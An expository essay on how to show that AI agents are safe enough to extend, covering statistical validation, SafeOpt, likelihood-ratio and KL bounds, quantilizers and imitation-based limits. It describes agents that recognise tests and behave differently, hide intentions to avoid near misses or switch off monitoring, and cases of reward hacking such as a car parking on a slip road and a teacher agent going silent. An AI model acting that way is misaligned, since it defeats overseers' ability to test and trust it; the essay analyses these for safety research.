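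Small proportions add up, however. If each action has a probability δ of being an exception, independently of the others, the probability of at least one exception in n actions is

1 − (1 − δ)^n.

If δ is 0.01, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one exception. If δ is one in a million, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has only a 0.1 per cent chance, but across a thousand such runs the chance is again 63 per cent.

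A company might accept those odds if an exception wastes a few hours of work, and it could insure against larger losses. So the condition is reasonable for frequent actions that do limited damage. For existential risks, it is open to the same objection as averaging over typical inputs. The calculation also assumes that agents come across exceptions by chance, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring option may tend to choose them.

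## How can anything be known to be safe with room to spare, and can that knowledge be extended step by step?

A regulator can accept an action sequence for being close to a safe one only if somebody knows that the safe one is safe by a sufficient margin. Osogami suggests learning this from experience. People may count an agent as strongly acceptable if it shows no symptoms of unacceptable behaviour for a certain period. He thinks that, given how existing language models have behaved, one might count any model trained with at most 10^24 operations as strongly acceptable. He also wants people to extend the reference set, perhaps as a community, by using an option that the criterion accepts, watching it for a while and adding it to the set if it behaves well.

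He does not say how long the period should be. The answer depends on how rare a failure has to be.

### What a clean record can show

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, independently each time, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 travel bookings without a failure support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, but a claim of below one in a million would need three million.

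If society allows at most one failure per million runs, those three million runs show only that the agent is acceptable. Showing a safety margin requires more runs. If one extra action could add up to 0.5 failures per million runs, the agent in the reference set must fail at most 0.5 times per million, which takes six million clean runs to show. If the extra action could add 0.9, the agent must fail at most 0.1 times per million, which takes 30 million.

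These figures are also averages, but Osogami's rule on length depends on the most dangerous sequence. An agent with only 20 possible actions has about 10^13 (20^10) ten-step sequences, and three million runs would cover at most three in ten million of them.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software was this reliable.

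They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first, or about 114,000 years.

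An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have believed roughly that before the test began.

Earlier trust can come from experience with similar products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is the same kind as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. In Osogami's argument, relying on similar products would also be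 circular, because the reference set is supposed to be the part that doesn't depend on similarity.

A program can also have many faults that a clean record would not reveal. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. In their own example, a command and control system, engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The frequent faults appeared first, so later faults took longer to find and fixing them improved the system less.

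Nobody could record a case of human extinction, so regulators would have to count lesser symptoms, such as an agent trying to switch off its monitoring. They would then need some reason to think that an agent that was going to cause a catastrophe would show such symptoms first.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

All this arithmetic assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real operation, and that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. With ordinary software, engineers can make tests representative mainly by choosing realistic inputs. But an agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use, even if the input is realistic.

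Osogami compares this to how people behave in job interviews and industrial product tests, and cites the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so the cars would have passed the laboratory test even if it had been repeated a million times.

The problem is becoming more serious because, as of late 2026, the newest models show more signs than their predecessors of recognising tests. Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but it makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an agent recognises 99 tests in 100 and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of three million clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they support a failure rate of one in 10,000, not one in a million. In practice, the regulator also wouldn't know what share of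 the tests the agent had recognised.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years. Computers had become fast enough for engineers to simulate very long periods of testing, so the main doubt had moved from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. The same applies to an AI agent, because a developer can run it in a simulated office three million times but may be unable to make the office convincing.

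Osogami's procedure relies on live use, which avoids this problem. An option goes into use only after the similarity argument has shown it to be acceptable, so people are not supposed to run any unacceptable risk while they collect evidence. But the risk adds up over the trial. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, the most that society allows, it has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in three million runs. That may be tolerable if a failure means a wrong booking, but not if it means an irreversible catastrophe.

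Long tasks increase the time needed. Teams of dozens of agents already work on single projects for days. If one project takes ten days, three million projects would take about 82,000 years of running time. A developer running 1,000 teams in parallel would need 82 years, and the agents would be out of date long before then.

Littlewood and Strigini do not rule out using such systems. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, society can openly decide to accept a less demanding one, at least at first. They object to treating good engineering practice as proof that a system meets the original requirement. They also write that many readers credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

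### Why the guarantee stops after one step

Let us grant that the reference set is sound, and that every option z₀ in it has a margin of at least ε. The Lipschitz proof covers options within a distance of ε. For an option z at a distance of kε, the same inequality gives

g0(z) ≤ g0(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + kε = (k − 1)ε.

When k is 1, the bound is zero, so z is acceptable. When k is 2, the bound is ε, which is above zero, so z may or may not be acceptable. This is why evidence about 1,000 actions can support 1,001 but not 1,002.

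To go further, someone has to take a new measurement. In the bridge example, the stress at 20 tonnes was two units below the limit and each extra tonne added at most one unit, so the engineer can allow lorries of up to 22 tonnes by calculation alone. Suppose a gauge on the bridge then shows that the stress during a 21-tonne crossing is 1.8 units below the limit. The engineer can now allow up to 22.8 tonnes. The weight limit rises by 0.8 tonnes because the extra tonne added only 0.2 units of stress, not the full unit the engineer had to allow for.

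If an option became strongly acceptable as soon as it was acceptable, nobody would need the gauge. Evidence about 1,000 actions would make 1,001 actions acceptable, and therefore strongly acceptable. That would make 1,002 acceptable, and so on up to a billion.

This resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. If both claims are true, a million grains are not a heap. Philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. Some, including Williamson, hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know that number.

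For AI agents, the fault is easier to find. The risk function has a definite boundary at zero, so if any length is unacceptable, there is a first unacceptable length. The claim that one more action never makes an acceptable length unacceptable is false at that point. Osogami does not make this claim. His rule goes from "strongly acceptable" only to the weaker "acceptable", so it can't be applied again until new evidence restores the margin.

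The paradox returns if the new evidence is too weak. Society might allow one failure in 100,000 runs, while the regulator approves each new length after only 1,000 clean runs. An agent whose true failure rate has risen to one in 10,000, ten times the limit, would still have a 90 per cent chance of passing. If the rate stayed there through ten more extensions, the agent would have a better than one in three chance of passing every test. Each approval would look as well supported as the last. The same danger arises with chains of approved medical devices, where each device resembles an earlier one.

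A test of 300,000 runs would almost certainly catch an agent that fails ten times as often as allowed. But going from 10 actions to 1,000, one action at a time, would take 990 such tests, or about 300 million runs. A regulator who counts failures also has to wait for one before stopping the process, whereas the engineer on the bridge can see the margin shrinking and stop before the bridge fails.

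### SafeOpt

SafeOpt is a method for this kind of stepwise extension. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2015) designed it for problems such as choosing electrode settings that help patients recover from spinal cord injuries. Some settings are painful or harmful, and nobody knows in advance which ones. SafeOpt looks for the best setting while trying to avoid every setting x whose result, f(x), is below a safety threshold, h. In Osogami's terms, the risk of x is h − f(x).

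The algorithm starts from a *seed*, a set containing at least one setting that people already know to be safe. After each trial, it updates a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every setting an estimated result and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near settings it has tried and larger elsewhere. The algorithm then forms a confidence interval for each setting,

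estimate ± β × standard deviation,

where β controls how cautious it is.

Let ℓ(x) be the lower end of the interval for a setting x that the algorithm has already accepted. It accepts a new setting x′ if

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is the earlier Lipschitz rule, except that it uses a pessimistic estimate of the result at x instead of a known margin. The method next tries the accepted setting with the widest interval among those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set.

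For the robot whose safe top speed was either 1.0 or 0.8 metres per second, a test at 0.6 gave a margin of 0.4 in both cases, so the engineers could not tell which speed was the true limit. Now suppose they know that L is at most 2, can measure the margin exactly, and always test at the highest speed they have accepted so far.

| Speed tested (m/s) | Margin if g0 = v − 1.0 | New limit | Margin if g0 = 2(v − 0.8) | New limit |
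|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | not tested | 0.8 |

The second test, at 0.8, is safe for both robots and shows which one the engineers have. They stop if it is the steeper one, but with the gentler one each test takes them half of the remaining way to 1.0. Uncertainty makes them stop earlier. If their lower estimate of the margin is always 0.05 below the true value, they can approach 0.95 but not pass it.

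Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. They tested it on measurements from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. An ordinary search algorithm soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings and very rarely chose an unsafe one.

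SafeOpt may never reach the best safe setting, because unsafe settings can lie in the way. Say the robot's arm shakes dangerously between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second but runs smoothly from 1.1 to 1.5. To accept a speed of 1.2, the algorithm would need a margin at some lower speed large enough to cover the distance to 1.2. But a margin that large would also imply that 1.0 is safe, which is false. If L is right, no safe speed below the unsafe range can have such a margin, so the algorithm stays below 0.9. It could reach the higher speeds only if someone gave it a second seed there, or if it could get around the unsafe range by changing another setting.

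This limitation does no harm when distance is the length of an action sequence and damage is irreversible. Later actions can't undo the damage, so if the most dangerous sequence of 5,000 actions carries too much risk, so does the most dangerous sequence of 6,000. But when distance is measured between the actions themselves, unsafe behaviours can separate safe ones. For example, an agent can safely leave an invoice alone, or pay it and mark it as paid. If it pays without marking the invoice, someone may pay again, and if it marks the invoice without paying, the supplier gets nothing. Both single changes are unsafe, so an algorithm that makes one change at a time never reaches the safe combination.

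### Choosing the constants

SafeOpt's guarantee requires confidence intervals that contain the true result for every setting in every round at once. Setting β = 2 does not ensure this, because under the model, an interval of two standard deviations on each side contains the true result for a single setting only about 95 per cent of the time. There are formulas for a β that meets the requirement, but they often produce intervals so wide that the algorithm cannot leave its seed.

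Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, usually a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. To test the effect, they generated 100 artificial functions and 10,000 sets of measurements for each. With β = 2, an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets gave intervals that missed the true function somewhere, though the number varied enormously between functions.

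In 10,000 runs of SafeOpt, the rule of thumb did even worse than the valid formula with the mistaken norm bound described earlier.

| How the intervals were set | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Valid formula, true norm | 0 |

Fiedler and colleagues knew the true norm only because they had built the function. They searched the mathematical literature for a way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge and found none. Engineers can't find a good β by trial and error either, because each error would be the kind of accident the algorithm is supposed to prevent. In a 2025 summary, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure in practice that such algorithms are safe if their safety depends on a bound on the norm.

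Their alternative is the algorithm described earlier, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, which decides what is safe using only L and a bound E on the measurement error. The Gaussian process now affects only which safe setting to try next, so engineers can adjust β without affecting safety. This change also means that Fiedler and colleagues no longer have a proof that the algorithm explores well, although it did in their experiments.

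Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, objected that both L and E are usually unknown too. They repeated the objection a year later, with Kiran Krishnan, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. Their method instead estimates the norm from the measurements. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far and chooses a norm near the top of their range. As results accumulate, the functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate improves. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

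The method's guarantee holds only if the true function comes from the same random source as the artificial ones. The paper acknowledges that in practice nobody has access to "nature's probability space". The method therefore replaces a guess about one number with an assumption about what kinds of function are likely. That assumption may be easier to defend for a pendulum, whose behaviour engineers understand well, than for an AI agent.

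A footnote in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* shows how sharply behaviour can change at the edge of safety. In its example, a system's distance from its resting point is multiplied by a factor a at every step. If a is 0.9999, the system settles back towards that point, and if a is 1.0001, it moves further and further away. After 100 steps, the distance is 0.99 times its original value in the first case and 1.01 times in the second. An observer would hardly notice the difference, and a test that required only 100 steps without symptoms would clear both systems. After 100,000 steps, the distance is 0.00005 times its original value in the first case and 22,000 times in the second.

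### Applying the method to agents

Osogami writes that his way of expanding the reference set is similar in spirit to such safe exploration. But his method lacks three things that SafeOpt relies on.

After every trial, SafeOpt gets a measurement, such as the activity of a muscle, that shows how much margin is left. A run of an AI agent either ends in catastrophe or does not, so, as with the deletion command, there is no rising stress to measure. Littlewood and Strigini say the same of most software. A failure rate varies gradually, but estimating it even once can take millions of runs.

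Developers might gauge the margin of safety by counting near misses, such as an agent's attempts to delete something that its account does not allow it to delete. Such attempts are more common than disasters, and a rising count would be a reason to stop extending the agent's limit. Developers could learn from experience how many near misses there are for each everyday accident, but they have no such experience with unprecedented catastrophes. An agent that was hiding its intentions would also try to avoid producing near misses.

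SafeOpt also assumes that one trial does not affect the next. Sui and colleagues chose this simpler case because it allows stronger guarantees. But an agent's trials can change files, prices and people's beliefs. The first 1,000 action sequences that a regulator approves may change the conditions under which the 1,001st begins, so even an accurate record may describe conditions that no longer exist.

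Finally, SafeOpt assumes that the system under test stays the same, but developers often replace the model inside an agent. In other kinds of engineering, designers can build trust gradually by strengthening the weakest part, testing it and leaving the new version in service long enough to collect a record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this can fail even for mechanical structures, where strengthening one part may shift the strain to another that cannot bear it. In some large software systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures. If an updated model needs three million new runs, the developer may release the next update before those runs are finished.

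A developer can reduce the burden by requiring less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never assumed a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. A developer could support a claim of one in 10,000 for an AI agent with 30,000 failure-free runs, if the agent did not recognise them as tests. The other mechanisms would then have to work in the situations where the agent fails. In experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If a developer uses a second copy of a model to check the first, the same inputs are likely to be hard for both.

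## Is closeness to a trusted policy a better criterion than closeness to a trusted action?

Osogami's criterion accepts an action because it resembles a safe one, so it needs the Lipschitz condition to rule out sudden jumps in risk. Other proposals compare how often two agents take each action, regardless of which actions resemble each other. They accept a new agent if it is not much more likely than a trusted agent to take any given action. If careful programmers type the deletion command with the extra space once in ten million clean-ups, an agent that is close to them in this sense will also type it very rarely, even though that command is one character away from the right one.

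### Multiplying a small risk

A course of action, h, is the full record of a run, with every action the agent takes and everything it observes in between. Let τ be a trusted policy, such as that of careful human staff, and let π be the new agent's policy. The *likelihood-ratio bound* requires that, for every course of action,

π(h) ≤ c × τ(h),

where π(h) and τ(h) are the probabilities of h under the two policies and c is a fixed number. The probability of a disaster is the sum of the probabilities of all the courses of action that end in one. Adding up the inequality over those courses gives

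P(disaster under π) ≤ c × P(disaster under τ).

If the trusted policy has a 10^-8 chance of causing a disaster in a run and c is 100, the new agent's chance is at most 10^-6.

The proof doesn't require a measure of distance between actions or assume that similar actions carry similar risks. It holds even if a disastrous course of action differs from a harmless one by a single key press, as with the combination lock, and even if nobody knows which courses of action are disastrous.

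Calculating the ratio π(h)/τ(h) doesn't require a model of the world either. The probability of a course of action is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the world's responses to them. The responses are equally probable whichever agent is acting, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. That leaves only the probabilities of the agents' actions, which developers can often calculate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this fact.

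The cancellation fails if the world responds differently to the new agent. One trader who sells a block of shares moves the price slightly, but ten thousand copies of an agent that all sell on the same morning could start a panic. We could not estimate the chance of such a panic from the records of individual traders.

The result also depends on the trusted policy's disaster rate, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 10^-8 takes about 300 million runs without a disaster. People who drive or dispense medicines have built up records that long, but AI agents in most jobs have not. Under the bound, ordinary mistakes can also be up to c times as common, so if the staff get one invoice in 200 wrong, an agent with c = 100 could get half of them wrong.

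### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that obeys this kind of bound while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. To illustrate the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If the program always picks the most profitable plan, it may pick one that crashes the market.

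Taylor's *quantilizer* picks at random from the better plans of a trusted source. For example, the source might be experienced human traders, whose trading plans are ranked by expected profit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the top 1 per cent of these plans and chooses among them with the same relative probabilities as the traders. It is 1/q = 100 times as likely as the traders to choose any plan it keeps, and it never chooses the others, so it satisfies the likelihood-ratio bound with c = 100.

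No other policy that obeys this bound has a higher expected profit. To maximise it, one multiplies the best plan's probability by 100, then the next best plan's, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1, which happens after exactly 1 per cent of the traders' plans.

If every plan that would crash the market is also very profitable, all of them are in the top 1 per cent, and the chance of a crash rises by the full factor of 100. If they are all unprofitable, the chance falls to zero. A designer who doesn't know which is true has to allow for the hundredfold increase.

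The bound restricts useful behaviour as much as harmful behaviour. With c = 100, the quantilizer performs about as well as someone who asks 100 traders for a plan and picks one of the best. If the designer wants an idea that traders would have only once in a billion attempts, c has to be about a billion for the agent to find it reliably. A disaster with a probability of 10^-8 under the trusted policy could then be certain. The method therefore works only if the trusted policy produces the desired improvement much more often than the feared disaster.

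### Other ways to measure closeness

Limiting the ratio at each step may be easier for a developer than limiting it over a whole run, but the ratios multiply. If each action may be up to 1.1 times as likely as under the trusted policy, a sequence of 100 actions may be up to 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely. A disaster with a probability of 10^-8 under the trusted policy could then have a probability of more than 10^-4 under the AI's policy. Keeping the overall ratio to at most 100 over 1,000 actions would require a limit of about 1.0046 at each step.

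*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 allows the probability of a disaster to rise from 10^-8 to just over 0.01, making it about a million times as likely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that when an agent maximises its reward under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that are best for its reward. Moving one percentage point of probability counts the same towards the limit wherever it goes, so the agent gains most by moving it to those actions. This happens even if the trusted policy is perfect, so the agent can become more likely to take dangerous actions if those are the most rewarding.

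Developers of language models have usually relied on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π ‖ τ) = sum over h of π(h) × ln(π(h)/τ(h)).

This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new policy's actions, measured in *nats*. If the trusted policy approves half of all loan applications and the new one approves 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. One can think of it as how much evidence, on average, a decision by the new policy gives an observer that the new policy made it rather than the trusted one.

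KL divergence has one advantage over total variation for safety. A policy that sometimes does something the trusted policy never does has infinite KL divergence from it, so any finite limit rules that policy out. A limit on KL divergence gives much less protection against things that the trusted policy does only rarely. If an event has probability p under the trusted policy, another policy can make it certain, and otherwise behave like the trusted policy, with a KL divergence of ln(1/p). For a disaster with a probability of 10^-8, that is 18.4 nats.

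The *χ² divergence* is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1, so it penalises large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a total variation of 0.99, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a χ² divergence of 99 from its trusted policy. The table considers a disaster that has a probability of 10^-8 under the trusted policy. It shows how likely other policies could make that disaster if they only had to be as close to the trusted policy as the quantilizer is by one of these measures.

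| Limit on the new policy | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 100 | 0.000001 |
| χ² divergence at most 99 | about 0.001 |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | about 0.28 |
| Total variation at most 0.99 | about 0.99 |

A cap on the likelihood ratio also limits the other three, but none of them implies a useful cap on the ratio.

Averages over inputs hide rare differences in the same way, as Osogami feared. If two agents differ only on one prompt in a billion, by 18.4 nats, their average divergence is about 0.00000002 nats. But a developer doesn't have to find that prompt if the limit is part of how the agent chooses its actions. Cohen and colleagues built a network that cannot exceed a given KL divergence from its reference model on any input, although the developer still has to know that the reference model is safe on all of them.

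### Where small differences lead

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how an agent can stay close to a trusted policy at every step and still lead to a very different outcome. The agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and its trusted policy imitates a standard dosing program. The designers care about the patient's health, but the agent's reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent trained on this reward can learn to give slightly smaller doses than the trusted policy. Each dose looks reasonable, but the effects accumulate, and the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

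Comparing the doses means comparing *action distributions*, the probabilities of each action in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a, with later moments counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over t of γ^t × [1 if the agent is in s and takes a at time t, otherwise 0].

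In the insulin example, the two policies' action distributions are close, but their occupancy measures are far apart because patients spend their time at different glucose levels under each policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the average difference between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement on the trusted policy. Their counterexample contains a good state that the agent can leave but never re-enter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trusted policy leaves this state with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and the new policy with a probability of 2 per cent. The two action distributions there are only about 0.004 nats apart. Yet the share of time spent in the good state, rather than the bad state that follows it, falls from a half to a third. If the agent's reward wrongly favours the bad state, the agent gains more from switching to the new policy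 than it loses through the penalty. The result holds for KL divergence, χ² divergence and all other measures in the same family, and for any fixed way of scaling the penalty.

The likelihood-ratio bound on whole courses of action avoids this problem. The time an agent spends in a state is an average over its courses of action, so if none of them becomes more than c times as likely, the agent can't spend more than c times as long in any state. In the counterexample, the agent leaves the good state only once, so no course of action becomes more than twice as likely, and the bad state's share of the time rises by only a third. The result counts against checking the average step, as a developer does when penalising divergence at each step of a long task.

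With occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove something positive. Let r be the correlation between the agent's reward and the true reward under the trusted policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (apparent gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations and χ² compares the occupancy measures. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the agent's own reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If its own reward rises by only 0.5, the lower limit is negative, and the true reward may have fallen. The formula concerns average reward, so it cannot exclude a disaster that is too rare to affect the average much.

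They tested both kinds of closeness in five settings. One was the insulin task. In the others, an agent drove cars merging onto a motorway, set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, watered tomatoes in a small grid, or answered users as a chatbot. Each agent's reward had a flaw. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all cars, and an agent without any limit learned to park on the slip road, which blocked the cars behind it indefinitely but kept the motorway traffic moving fast. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The insulin and traffic figures are in thousands.

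| Setting | Trusted policy | No limit | Close in actions (KL) | Close in occupancy (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Closeness in actions prevented the worst results in all five tasks. It also improved on the trusted policy in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks, but made almost no difference in the pandemic task and did slightly worse in the insulin task. Closeness in occupancy improved on the trusted policy in all five. Closeness in actions can therefore be useful despite the impossibility result, but it needs support from tests in the setting where people will use it.

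These figures overstate how well both methods would do in practice, because each is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A real designer couldn't choose the strength that way, since the true reward is what the designer was unable to write down. The choice matters a lot. With insulin, an occupancy penalty five times the best strength gave −113.3, worse than the trusted policy.

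Measuring occupancy also requires observing states. Laidlaw and colleagues ran both policies in a simulator and trained another network to predict which policy had produced a given state and action. A hospital could do this with simulated patients before treating a real one, but no such simulator exists for the catastrophes that concern Osogami. A developer can calculate the ratio for a whole course of action from the agents' probabilities, so the ratio is more practical in this respect.

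When a language model only writes text, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states. The state is the text so far, each text can arise from only one sequence of words, and adding a word has only one possible result. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the total KL divergence between action distributions then equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. So the chatbot's last two figures in the table differ only because one uses KL and the other χ². The equivalence no longer holds once a model uses tools, because the same command can have different results and different commands can have the same result.

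### Closeness to an imitation

A developer who wants to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of careful humans has to know how likely those humans are to take each action. Nobody can look up these probabilities, so developers instead train a model to imitate people and then keep the agent close to that model. A language model trained to predict human writing is one such model.

Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be close to a model that imitates people but far from the people themselves. Suppose a bank's staff never approve a transfer without a signature, but a model trained on their records gives such approvals a probability of 1 per cent. KL(staff ‖ model) is only 0.01 nats, so the model counts as an excellent imitation. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite KL divergence from the staff, because it sometimes does what they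 never do. The likelihood-ratio bound has the same weakness, because with c = 100 it allows an agent to approve unsigned transfers every time.

Training does little to prevent this. It penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but only slightly for giving some probability to things they never do. In an unfamiliar situation, a model that learns well should also spread its probability over many actions, because it has little evidence of what people would do.

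The main theorem in the paper concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and starts by giving more weight to shorter programs. Any hypothesis about how the staff behave has an altered version in which they behave the same way until a certain event happens, and from then on do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If the event has never happened, both versions fit the records equally well, however much data there is. The altered version starts with less weight only because its program is longer. If the addition takes 30 bits, the altered version keeps at least 2^-30 of the original's weight.

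Once the event happens, the agent can switch to maximising its reward, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most those 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it continues. According to the theorem, no matter how safely the humans behaved, some policy achieves almost the highest possible reward after any event that has never happened before, within a KL limit that depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the event and the reward.

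More training data hardly helps. Unprecedented events become more complex as data accumulates, because the simple ones have already happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

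No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem shows only that a policy of this kind exists within the limit, not that training would find it. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent received more reward when an automatic program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

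With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and the program rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up most of the budget. After that, the model predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it tried the same thing with less success.

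GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher was better. The agent with 10 nats won 15.3 per cent of the time against the original model, and the agent with 20 nats won 11.3 per cent, so training had made the teacher worse in both cases. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the first agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

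Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the teacher behave more normally. The teacher was silent about as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the divergence per token had fallen. A developer who tracks only the average divergence per token could therefore see the agent getting closer to the model while the agent's behaviour got worse.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. As the theory implies, the model predicted silence, a simple behaviour, too readily. But the theory also requires nearly optimal behaviour to be simple in general, and this experiment doesn't test that. A teacher's silence is also far less harmful than a catastrophe.

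### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the agent close to a more cautious imitator. The imitator keeps every hypothesis about the humans that is still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose the staff send an email with probability 0.7 and wait with probability 0.3 under one hypothesis, and do each with probability 0.5 under another. The imitator then sends the email with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3, and asks a human what to do with the remaining probability of 0.2.

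If the true description of the staff is among the hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. An agent that gives each action at most c times the imitator's probability therefore gives it at most c times the staff's, and the same reasoning works for KL divergence. If the staff would never do something, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and an agent within a finite limit can't do it. Cohen and colleagues describe the difference as a change from avoiding what one knows the humans would never do to avoiding what they *might* never do.

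One drawback is that a human has to be available when the agent asks. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. The probability therefore tends to zero, but it may do so slowly. For example, if it fell as t^-0.4, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent would ask only about once in 250 steps after a million steps, but it would have asked more than 6,000 times by then.

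The threshold for keeping a hypothesis must also be very low for us to be confident that the true description is among those kept. If the shortest program that describes the staff is 1,000 bits long, its starting weight is about 10^-301, and the threshold has to be lower still. The imitator then keeps a vast number of hypotheses, and it asks more often when more of them disagree. In an extreme case, it would give every action zero probability and only ask.

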